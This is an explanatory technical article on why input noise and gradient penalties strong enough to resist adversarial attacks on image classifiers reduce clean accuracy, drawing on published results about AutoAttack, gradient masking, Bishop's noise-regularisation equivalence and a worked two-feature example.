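# Why input noise and gradient penalties strong enough to stop adversarial examples lower test accuracy

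## Adversarial examples, test accuracy and the two smoothing methods

An adversarial example is a model input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model mislabels it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks trained in the ordinary way have this weakness, and they have proposed many defences. Two of the simplest change only how the network is trained. One adds random noise to the training images. The other adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when small changes to an image sharply change the network's error. Both methods make the network's output vary more smoothly between similar images, and in small amounts both can improve accuracy on ordinary test images. In amounts large enough to stop adversarial examples, they usually lower that accuracy. Researchers still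 disagree about how much of the loss is inherent to the problem and how much is due to the methods.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A network with parameters $\theta$ turns this list into one score $z_i$ for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss small. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

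$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to its parameters. The same computation also gives the derivative with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, called the input gradient. It has one number per input value and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The 2024 forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that this makes it just as easy to adjust an image so that the network mislabels it as to adjust the network so that it labels the image correctly.

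A fuller description of the network's sensitivity is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value. Each row shows how one class's score responds to the pixels. The input gradient is a weighted mixture of those rows:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The weights $p_k - t_k$ depend on how much probability the network gives to wrong classes. If it gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the input gradient is almost zero, however large the Jacobian may be. That detail matters a good deal when someone tries to measure how robust a network is.

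Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 input values. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has 1,000 classes of photographs. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 input values.

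### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give $x + r$ that label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

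Later work mostly turns the question round. It fixes a size in advance and asks whether any change within it breaks the prediction. A change $\delta$ succeeds if the network labels $x + \delta$ as something other than $y$ and if $\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and it means little until one says how to measure the size of $\delta$. Two measures dominate:

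- The maximum norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single input value. An attacker with a budget in this norm may alter every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$.
- The Euclidean norm, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary distance. An attacker may spend it all on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

The usual budgets in the maximum norm are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so these budgets allow a shift of up to eight or four brightness levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, adopted both values, along with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. There is no fixed conversion between the two norms. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean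 length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 6.1, even though the budget per pixel is half as large, because the images have many more pixels.

Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same for every image within them. The budgets are a crude stand-in for changes that should not matter. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a slight rotation or colour shift can easily exceed the budget while leaving a cat recognisable.

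### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network; for the norms above, the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it quickly in general) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where the stated one failed.

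The simplest attack that uses the input gradient is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Projected gradient descent is the stronger version, which takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

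A robust accuracy figure is not worth much unless the attack is named, because the same network can score very differently under different attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a single CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% when they built the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy, without access to the network itself.

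The worst errors come from gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients, even though misclassified images still exist close to the originals. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference of that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. The warning signs they list include a one-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, random search finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and an attack failing on some images even when it can change them without limit.

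Both smoothing methods can cause gradient masking. A gradient penalty shrinks the gradients that most attacks follow, but a small gradient at an image does not guarantee that the loss stays low around it. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, point out that networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) can have a small gradient at an image and a steep rise in loss a short distance away. Noise can mask gradients if the classifier also adds it when making predictions, because each gradient then reflects one random draw and the attacker has to average over many draws to get a useful direction. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that masking is often the main source of such defences'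 apparent robustness, and that a defence can pass the usual checks for symptoms of masking even when masking explains its score.

The standard test of adversarial robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of them.

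1. The first is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget and halves when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stalled; the search then resumes from the best point so far.
2. The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide its gradient merely by having very large scores.
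3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients at all.

The reason for the second loss is the vanishing gradient described above. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that finite-precision arithmetic rounded nearly every entry of the input gradient to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predictions. This network's robust accuracy seemed to be 79.67% under the first attack alone, but it was 40.22% under all four. Another network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack and 0% under the second.

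Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It was still a popular benchmark in July 2026, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). AutoAttack is less reliable for classifiers that use randomness when they predict, so RobustBench excluded those from its rankings.

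### The two training objectives

Noise training replaces the loss at each training image with its average over noisy versions of that image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over labelled images and then over the noise. The noise $\delta$ is Gaussian and isotropic, meaning it has the same strength in every direction, and the noise level $\sigma$ is its standard deviation in each input value. Each noisy image keeps its original label. In practice, one averages over a few noisy copies of each image. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, used ten copies per image, with $\sigma = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10.

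Their argument for the method was that it does not depend on any particular attack. They said that training on adversarial examples strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, and leaves it vulnerable in the others. Random noise covers many directions and takes almost no computation to generate. They reported good results, but against attacks from 2017, most of which were weaker than AutoAttack. Goodfellow and colleagues had considered noise as a defence three years earlier and thought it very inefficient.

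A gradient penalty leaves the images alone and adds a term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_* \Big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The star marks the dual of the attacker's norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if the budget is in the maximum norm, and the gradient's Euclidean length if the budget is Euclidean. Many versions square the norm, and some penalise the Jacobian of the scores instead of the gradient of the loss. The idea predates adversarial examples. According to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in the early 1990s as "double backpropagation" to improve accuracy on new data.

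It was reasonable to hope that smoothing would also stop attacks, because an attacker who can make only small changes needs a steep loss, and robust networks do have shallow losses. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared two ImageNet networks of the same design. The absolute values of the input gradient summed to 3,892 on average in the normally trained network and to 37 in the one trained to resist attacks.

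Both methods were also attractive because they need less computation, since neither has to compute an attack during training. In 2019 Finlay and Oberman trained ImageNet networks with a gradient penalty in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Earlier teams had needed dozens or hundreds of processors and more than a week to train on adversarial examples at that scale.

### Adversarial training, and what counts as strong enough

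The method that both have to compete with is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form, in which half of the loss came from images altered by their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

For each image, adversarial training finds the change within the budget that increases the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image. Nobody can find that change exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent approximates it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. When they trained networks on one-step attacks at large budgets instead, the networks adapted to those attacks and had no resistance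 to multi-step ones.

The two smoothing methods can be seen as substitutes for the maximum in this formula that take less computation. Noise training replaces the maximum with an average over random changes. A gradient penalty uses an estimate of the maximum, based on the slope of the loss at the unaltered image. When the noise is weak, the two substitutes are nearly equivalent. How much computation they save depends on how many steps the attack in adversarial training takes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted passes through the network for each batch of images and found two for ordinary training, five with a gradient penalty and eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack.

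For the trade-off with clean accuracy, noise or a gradient penalty is strong enough to stop adversarial examples if the trained network has a robust accuracy well above zero at a standard budget under AutoAttack or a comparably strong attack. Ordinary training does not come near this. The normally trained ImageNet network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used as their baseline had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack at both 1/255 and 4/255. Robust accuracy well above zero is still a modest requirement. Even the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6% at 8/255, so it failed on a third of the test images.

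## What a classifier learns from noisy inputs

In noise training, the network's input is a noisy image $u = x + \delta$, but its target is the label of the clean image $x$. Many clean images could have produced the same $u$, and they may have different labels. The best prediction is therefore the average of these images' labels, with more weight on the images that are likelier given $u$.

### The average label

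Write the label as a vector $t$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Let $m(x)$ be the average label of the clean image $x$ (for most images, simply the correct label), $p(x)$ the density of clean images, and $\varphi_\sigma$ the density of the noise. The best prediction is

$$y^*(u) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] = \frac{\int m(x)\,p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(u-x)\,dx}{\int p(x)\,\varphi_\sigma(u-x)\,dx}.$$

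For squared error, the best prediction at a given $u$ is the mean of the labels that occur with it, because the mean has the smallest average squared distance to them. The same prediction minimizes cross-entropy, because $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ is smallest when $p$ equals the true class frequencies $q$.

If clean images are equally common everywhere within reach of the noise, $p(x)$ cancels and the formula becomes a convolution of $m$ with the noise density, which is a blurred copy of the original labelling. *Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) gives this result, on the condition that the training data cover the whole input space. If the label jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, the blurred label rises along an S-shaped curve over a distance of a few $\sigma$.

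Reed and colleagues also worked out how noise affects a single network unit that applies such an S-shaped function (the Gaussian cumulative distribution) to a weighted sum of its inputs. Averaging the unit's output over the noise is equivalent to replacing its weight vector $w$ with $w / \sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2}$. This hardly changes a short weight vector but shrinks a long one to a length just under $1/\sigma$, so the noise level limits how sharply the unit can respond.

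Blurring does not move a straight boundary between two classes, but it moves curved ones and can erase small regions. If a strip of one class, of width $w$, is surrounded by another class, the blurred label at the centre of the strip is $2\Phi(w/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution. When $w$ is less than about $1.35\sigma$, this falls below one half and the strip vanishes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that decision regions also shrink under randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input at prediction time. The shrinkage hurts some classes more than others, and training with noise does not necessarily fix it.

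Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied two-class problems in which the final classifier uses randomised smoothing. They proved that when the separate regions of a class lie far apart, adding noise during training as well only lowers clean accuracy. When the regions are close together, training noise can help, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits suggest that real images are of this kind.

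Pal and Sulam also use the plain convolution, which is a rough approximation for images because it leaves out the weighting by density. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors with $\sigma = 0.25$ have a length of about 14, so the convolution would erase any ball-shaped region with a radius below about 14. That would matter if images of other classes filled the space around the ball, but almost every point in the space of possible pixel values looks like static, and $p(x)$ is practically zero there. The average has to be weighted by density because it runs only over images that actually occur.

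### A vote among training images

With a finite training set, the density $p(x)$ is a set of spikes at the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the integrals become sums:

$$y^*(u) = \frac{\sum_i t_i \, e^{-\lVert u - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert u - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}.$$

At an input $u$, the target of noise training is a weighted average of the training labels, with less weight on images further from $u$. Koistinen and Holmstrom (1991) derived this formula in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* and pointed out that statisticians had used it since 1964 as kernel regression. When $\sigma$ is small, the nearest training image determines the prediction almost entirely. As $\sigma$ grows, more images contribute, and in the limit every input gets the same prediction, the overall class frequencies.

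A real network trained with noise does not necessarily learn this kernel vote. Koistinen and Holmstrom trained small networks on an artificial problem with two classes and four input values, choosing the noise level by cross-validation. With 176 training points, the error rate was 21.0% without noise and 14.5% with it, compared with a best possible rate of 11.6%. The kernel vote had an error rate of 16.4%, so the noise-trained network did better than the formula it was supposed to approximate. In a curve-fitting task, the kernel vote did better than the network.

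One reason for the difference is that noise is continuous, so training practically never repeats a noisy input. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) analyses this for diffusion models, image generators whose networks learn to remove noise. It models the network as dividing the input space into regions and making one prediction in each. After a finite amount of training, each prediction estimates the average of the best predictions for the inputs in its region. The same reasoning applies to a classifier, so the choice of regions matters a great deal. The kernel vote relies on distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to what a picture shows. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that two classes can be well separated even when an image of one class is closer to an image of the other than to any other image of its own class. Image classifiers are useful because they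 group inputs in better ways than by pixel distance.

### Weak noise as a squared-gradient penalty

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows how to calculate what weak input noise adds to the loss without any knowledge of the data. The calculation applies, for example, to a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and the squared error $(y - t)^2$.

1. Expand the output around the clean input, with $g$ for its gradient and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives:
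$$y(x+\delta) \approx y(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

2. Subtract $t$, square, and keep everything up to second order in the noise:
$$(y-t)^2 + 2(y-t)\,g^\top\delta + (g^\top\delta)^2 + (y-t)\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

3. Average over the noise. Each $\delta_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and different entries are independent, so the term linear in $\delta$ disappears:
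$$(y-t)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert \nabla y \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 (y-t)\,\nabla^2 y.$$
Here $\nabla^2 y$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the output, one for each input value.

4. Average over the labels that occur at $x$, which turns $y - t$ in the last term into $y - m(x)$. Without noise, the best output is exactly $m(x)$. With weak noise it differs from $m(x)$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. At the minimum, the last term is therefore of order $\sigma^4$ and drops out.

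That leaves the ordinary error plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the output's gradient. (Bishop prints an extra factor of one half in the second-derivative term, which doesn't affect the result because the term drops out.) This penalty is safe to minimise directly because a squared gradient is never negative, whereas the second-derivative term has no lower bound. The argument needs weak noise and a network flexible enough to represent $m(x)$, the average label at each input, but the network doesn't have to fit every individual label.

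Training with noise and training with the squared-gradient penalty lead to slightly different functions, although Bishop concluded that they lead to the same one. The second-derivative term is negligible in size at the minimum, but it still changes with $y$, which moves the minimum a little. For example, suppose the target is $m(x) = \cos(kx)$ and the training inputs are spread evenly along the line. Noise training keeps a fraction $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$ of the wave's height, while the penalty with weight $\sigma^2$ keeps $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. At $\sigma k = 0.3$ these are 95.6% and 91.7%, so the penalty flattens the wave about twice as much as the noise does. Halving the penalty's weight makes the two agree closely. Both methods shrink fine patterns (large $k$) more than coarse ones.

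At $\sigma k = 3$, the noise leaves 1.1% of the wave and the penalty leaves 10%. Changing the weight to match them at this frequency would spoil the match at others. Leen (1994), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, extended Bishop's result to other distortions of the input, such as small rotations, and warned that the equivalence breaks down when the distortions are large, because terms of order $\sigma^4$ are then no longer negligible. The expansion is therefore a good approximation for the small amounts of noise that help accuracy, but unreliable for large amounts.

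### Cross-entropy and curvature

For cross-entropy, as for any smooth loss, the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 L\big),$$

where the trace adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, accordingly describe Gaussian noise as a curvature penalty. They contrast it with impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully on or off. Impulse noise changes a bright pixel downwards on average and a dark one upwards, so a term with the input gradient itself survives the averaging. With Gaussian noise the average change is zero and only curvature is left.

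This seems to contradict Bishop, whose penalty contains first derivatives and no curvature. The two accounts agree once one separates the curvature of the loss from the curvature of the network. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x^2 L = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J + \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the class scores $z_k$ and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The part with $J$ is a squared Jacobian with weights that depend on the probabilities. It is there even if the scores are straight-line functions of the input, because cross-entropy itself is curved. The sum over $k$ contains the curvature of the scores, multiplied by the prediction errors. Averaged over labels, those errors vanish when the predicted probabilities are right, so this part drops out at the minimum just as Bishop's did. In a ReLU network the scores are made of flat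 pieces, and their second derivatives are zero anyway except at the creases between pieces.

With two classes, the remaining term is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_x s \rVert^2$, where $s$ is the difference between the two scores. Bishop's formula for cross-entropy is equivalent when written in terms of scores. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derived the general version for noise added at every layer of a network, including the input. In small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the squared-Jacobian term was larger than their estimate of all the other terms combined, both before training and during the first 100 steps. When they trained networks with that term in place of the noise, the test loss followed almost the same course as with noise. They also proved that the term penalises functions with high-frequency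 components, which agrees with the wavy example.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. The penalty from weak noise, like the input gradient, therefore almost vanishes at images that the network classifies confidently. A network can reduce this penalty by becoming either flatter or more confident. Under strong noise, greater confidence is no longer enough, because some noisy copies land where the network is unsure.

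### Do the noise clouds overlap?

A common explanation for why strong noise lowers accuracy is that it makes the classes overlap. Noise turns each training image into a cloud of noisy copies. If the clouds around a cat image and a dog image are wide enough to overlap, the network gets contradictory labels for the same input. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) formalized this argument in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*. They proved that beyond a certain noise level, which depends on the training points, a noise-trained model may no longer be able to label all of its training data correctly.

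The theorem leaves open whether ordinary noise levels come near that threshold for real images, which depends on how far apart the images are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) compared all CIFAR-10 training images with different labels and found that even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in the maximum norm, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 8/255. For Gaussian noise, the relevant distance is Euclidean, which can be estimated from two other papers. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) gives a lower bound on any classifier's error on the CIFAR-10 training set under attack, and this bound is still zero at a Euclidean budget of 2. If two images with different labels were less than 4 apart, an attacker could move both to the midpoint and force an error on one, so practically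 all pairs with different labels must be at least 4 apart. For cats and dogs alone, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) reports a bound of zero at a budget of 3, which means every cat is at least 6 from every dog.

When we add noise to one of two training images a distance $D$ apart, the best classifier picks whichever image is closer to the noisy input. Only the part of the noise along the line between the images matters, and that part is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, no matter how many pixels the images have. The classifier makes a mistake when this part moves the input more than $D/2$ toward the other image, which happens with probability $\Phi(-D/2\sigma)$.

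| Distance between the images | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (about the closest in CIFAR-10) | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.3% |
| 6 (about the closest cat and dog) | $2 \times 10^{-33}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.13% |
| 18 (roughly typical) | below $10^{-280}$ | $10^{-72}$ | $1 \times 10^{-19}$ |

The typical distance of 18 is a rough estimate inferred from another result in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*. In that result, the noise level was half the average distance between cats and dogs, and any classifier must have an error rate of at least 25% at an attack budget of 3. These figures fit a noise level of about 9, and therefore a distance of about 18. Nobody trains classifiers on images with a noise level of 9, which is nine times the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

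Each CIFAR-10 image could be confused with any of the 45,000 training images that have other labels. Even if all 45,000 were at the minimum distance of 4, the total probability of a mistake at $\sigma = 0.25$ would be less than one in ten billion. At $\sigma = 1$, a few unusually close pairs get mixed up, but some classifier could still correctly label noisy versions of nearly all the other training images.

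Experiments also provide evidence against the idea that noise lowers accuracy mainly by making classes overlap. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) used the minimum distance between classes to predict the level of training noise beyond which accuracy should start to fall. Accuracy peaked at less than a fifth of that level on CIFAR-10 and at about twice that level on a simple two-dimensional data set. Accuracy on images thus starts to fall long before the noise makes classes overlap. Gao and colleagues found that more noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy and lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy, but given the distances between classes, overlap is unlikely to be the main reason.

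Overlap between training images therefore cannot explain most of the lost test accuracy. It is the wrong measure because a classifier could label every noisy training image correctly just by recognising which training image it came from. Thousands of pixels provide clues to the image's identity, and together those clues survive a great deal of noise. A test image has no copy in the training set, so the classifier needs features that the whole class shares to label it. Noise can hide those features even when it leaves each training image perfectly identifiable.

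### Small features that noise drowns

Suppose a feature is a pattern of pixel values with length 1, and the classifier measures how strongly an image contains it. Isotropic noise adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that measurement, so the feature's usefulness depends on how much it differs between classes, in Euclidean distance, compared with $\sigma$. Brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55. A fine texture that changes 50 values by 0.05 moves it by only 0.35, which is less than the measurement error from noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. Without noise, such a texture can still be an excellent clue to the class if it hardly varies within each class.

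A classifier with just two features shows what follows. There are two equally common classes, and each feature is Gaussian and independent of the other:

- The broad feature has a mean of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. On its own it gives an accuracy of 84.1%.
- The fine feature has means of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. On its own it gives 97.7%.

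The best classifier for this problem adds up the features with weights and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Each weight is the feature's mean in the positive class divided by its variance. Noise leaves the means alone and adds $\sigma^2$ to both variances, so noise training leads to the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{s_i^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean and $s_i$ the standard deviation without noise. Without noise the weights are 1 and 20, and the classifier relies mainly on the fine feature. At $\sigma = 0.5$ they are 0.80 and 0.77. The variance of the broad feature has gone from 1 to 1.25, which hardly matters, but that of the fine feature has gone from 0.01 to 0.26.

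The accuracy on clean inputs is $\Phi\big(w^\top\mu / \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 s_i^2}\big)$, and the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary is $w^\top\mu / \lVert w \rVert$. The last column gives the accuracy when an attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of 0.25.

| Noise level in training | Fine weight ÷ broad weight | Clean accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Accuracy under attack |
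|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98.7% | 0.25 | 49.9% |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 98.3% | 0.30 | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 88.2% | 0.86 | 80.0% |

The classifier trained without noise is very accurate, but its boundary passes so close to both class means that the attacker reduces its accuracy to chance. A little noise lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and improves robustness somewhat. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the boundary is more than three times as far from the class means as it is without noise, and clean accuracy is ten points lower. No amount of noise lowers clean accuracy below about 85% here, because the classifier can still use the broad feature.

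Noise training has found the best classifier for noisy inputs. On inputs with noise of 0.5, it is right 83.6% of the time, compared with only 68.7% for the classifier trained without noise. The clean accuracy test uses a different kind of input, in which the fine feature is perfectly readable. More data would not help, because training has already reached the weights that unlimited data would give.

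The example is much simpler than an image classifier, which can combine features in nonlinear ways. But it shows that noise can lower accuracy even with no conflicting labels and no shortage of data, which the overlap picture cannot explain. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found a similar effect for two Gaussian classes when an attacker, rather than noise, changes each feature by a fixed amount. The attacker can completely cancel any feature whose mean is smaller than that amount, making it useless even though it would have helped on clean inputs, whereas noise only reduces the feature's weight.

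They also found that there is no trade-off when the attacker's budget has the same shape as the spread of the data, larger in directions in which the classes vary more. The same classifier is then best at every budget. Noise behaves the same way. If the two features in the example had equal standard deviations, adding $\sigma^2$ would shrink both weights by the same factor, so the boundary would stay where it was and noise training would not lower clean accuracy.

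## Why the noise must be much larger than the attack it is meant to stop

In the example with two features, training noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ protected the classifier fairly well against an attacker who could move each input by 0.25. That noise moved inputs by about 0.6 on average, two or three times as far as the attack. The same noise level moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28, more than fifty times the usual Euclidean attack limit of 0.5. Noise gets longer as the number of input values grows, but almost none of the extra length lies in the direction an attacker would choose.

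### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the attack

Let $n$ be the direction in which an attacker would move an image, and let $v$ be a random direction, both unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The dot product $n^\top v$ measures how much of $v$ lies along $n$. If we choose the axes so that $n$ is the first one, the dot product is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and $v$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages $1/d$. The dot product therefore has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it is negative as often as positive.

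For CIFAR-10, $1/\sqrt{3072}$ is 0.018, which means an angle of about 89 degrees. For ImageNet it is 0.0026, and the angle is within a sixth of a degree of a right angle. Drawing many random directions hardly helps. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound: the chance that the dot product reaches a size $t$ is at most $2e^{-cdt^2}$ for some constant $c$, so it falls exponentially with the dimension $d$. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a random direction has at least a tenth of its length along the attacker's direction is about 3 in 100 million.

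Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of a change when a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs. The fast gradient sign method changes each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so the effects add up and the score shifts by $\varepsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. Random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$ if the weights are equal in size. Half the time, that shift lowers the loss. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, so $d = 784$ and the attack shifts the score 28 times as far as noise of the same length.

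In a control experiment in the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with two kinds of noise and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

| Training | Error rate under the one-step attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise of exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ | 90.4% |
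| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

Noise as large as the attack was practically useless. The noise-trained networks also had an average confidence of over 97% in their wrong answers. The 17.9% probably makes adversarial training look better than it was, because that network had trained on the same one-step attack that the test used.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies a distance $r$ from the image in direction $n$. Moving a distance $t$ along a random direction $v$ brings the image closer to the boundary by $t\,n^\top v$, so the image reaches it, going forwards or backwards, after a distance of $r/|n^\top v|$. This is typically about $\sqrt{d}\,r$, so a random change has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that reaches the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains a proof of this for linear classifiers.

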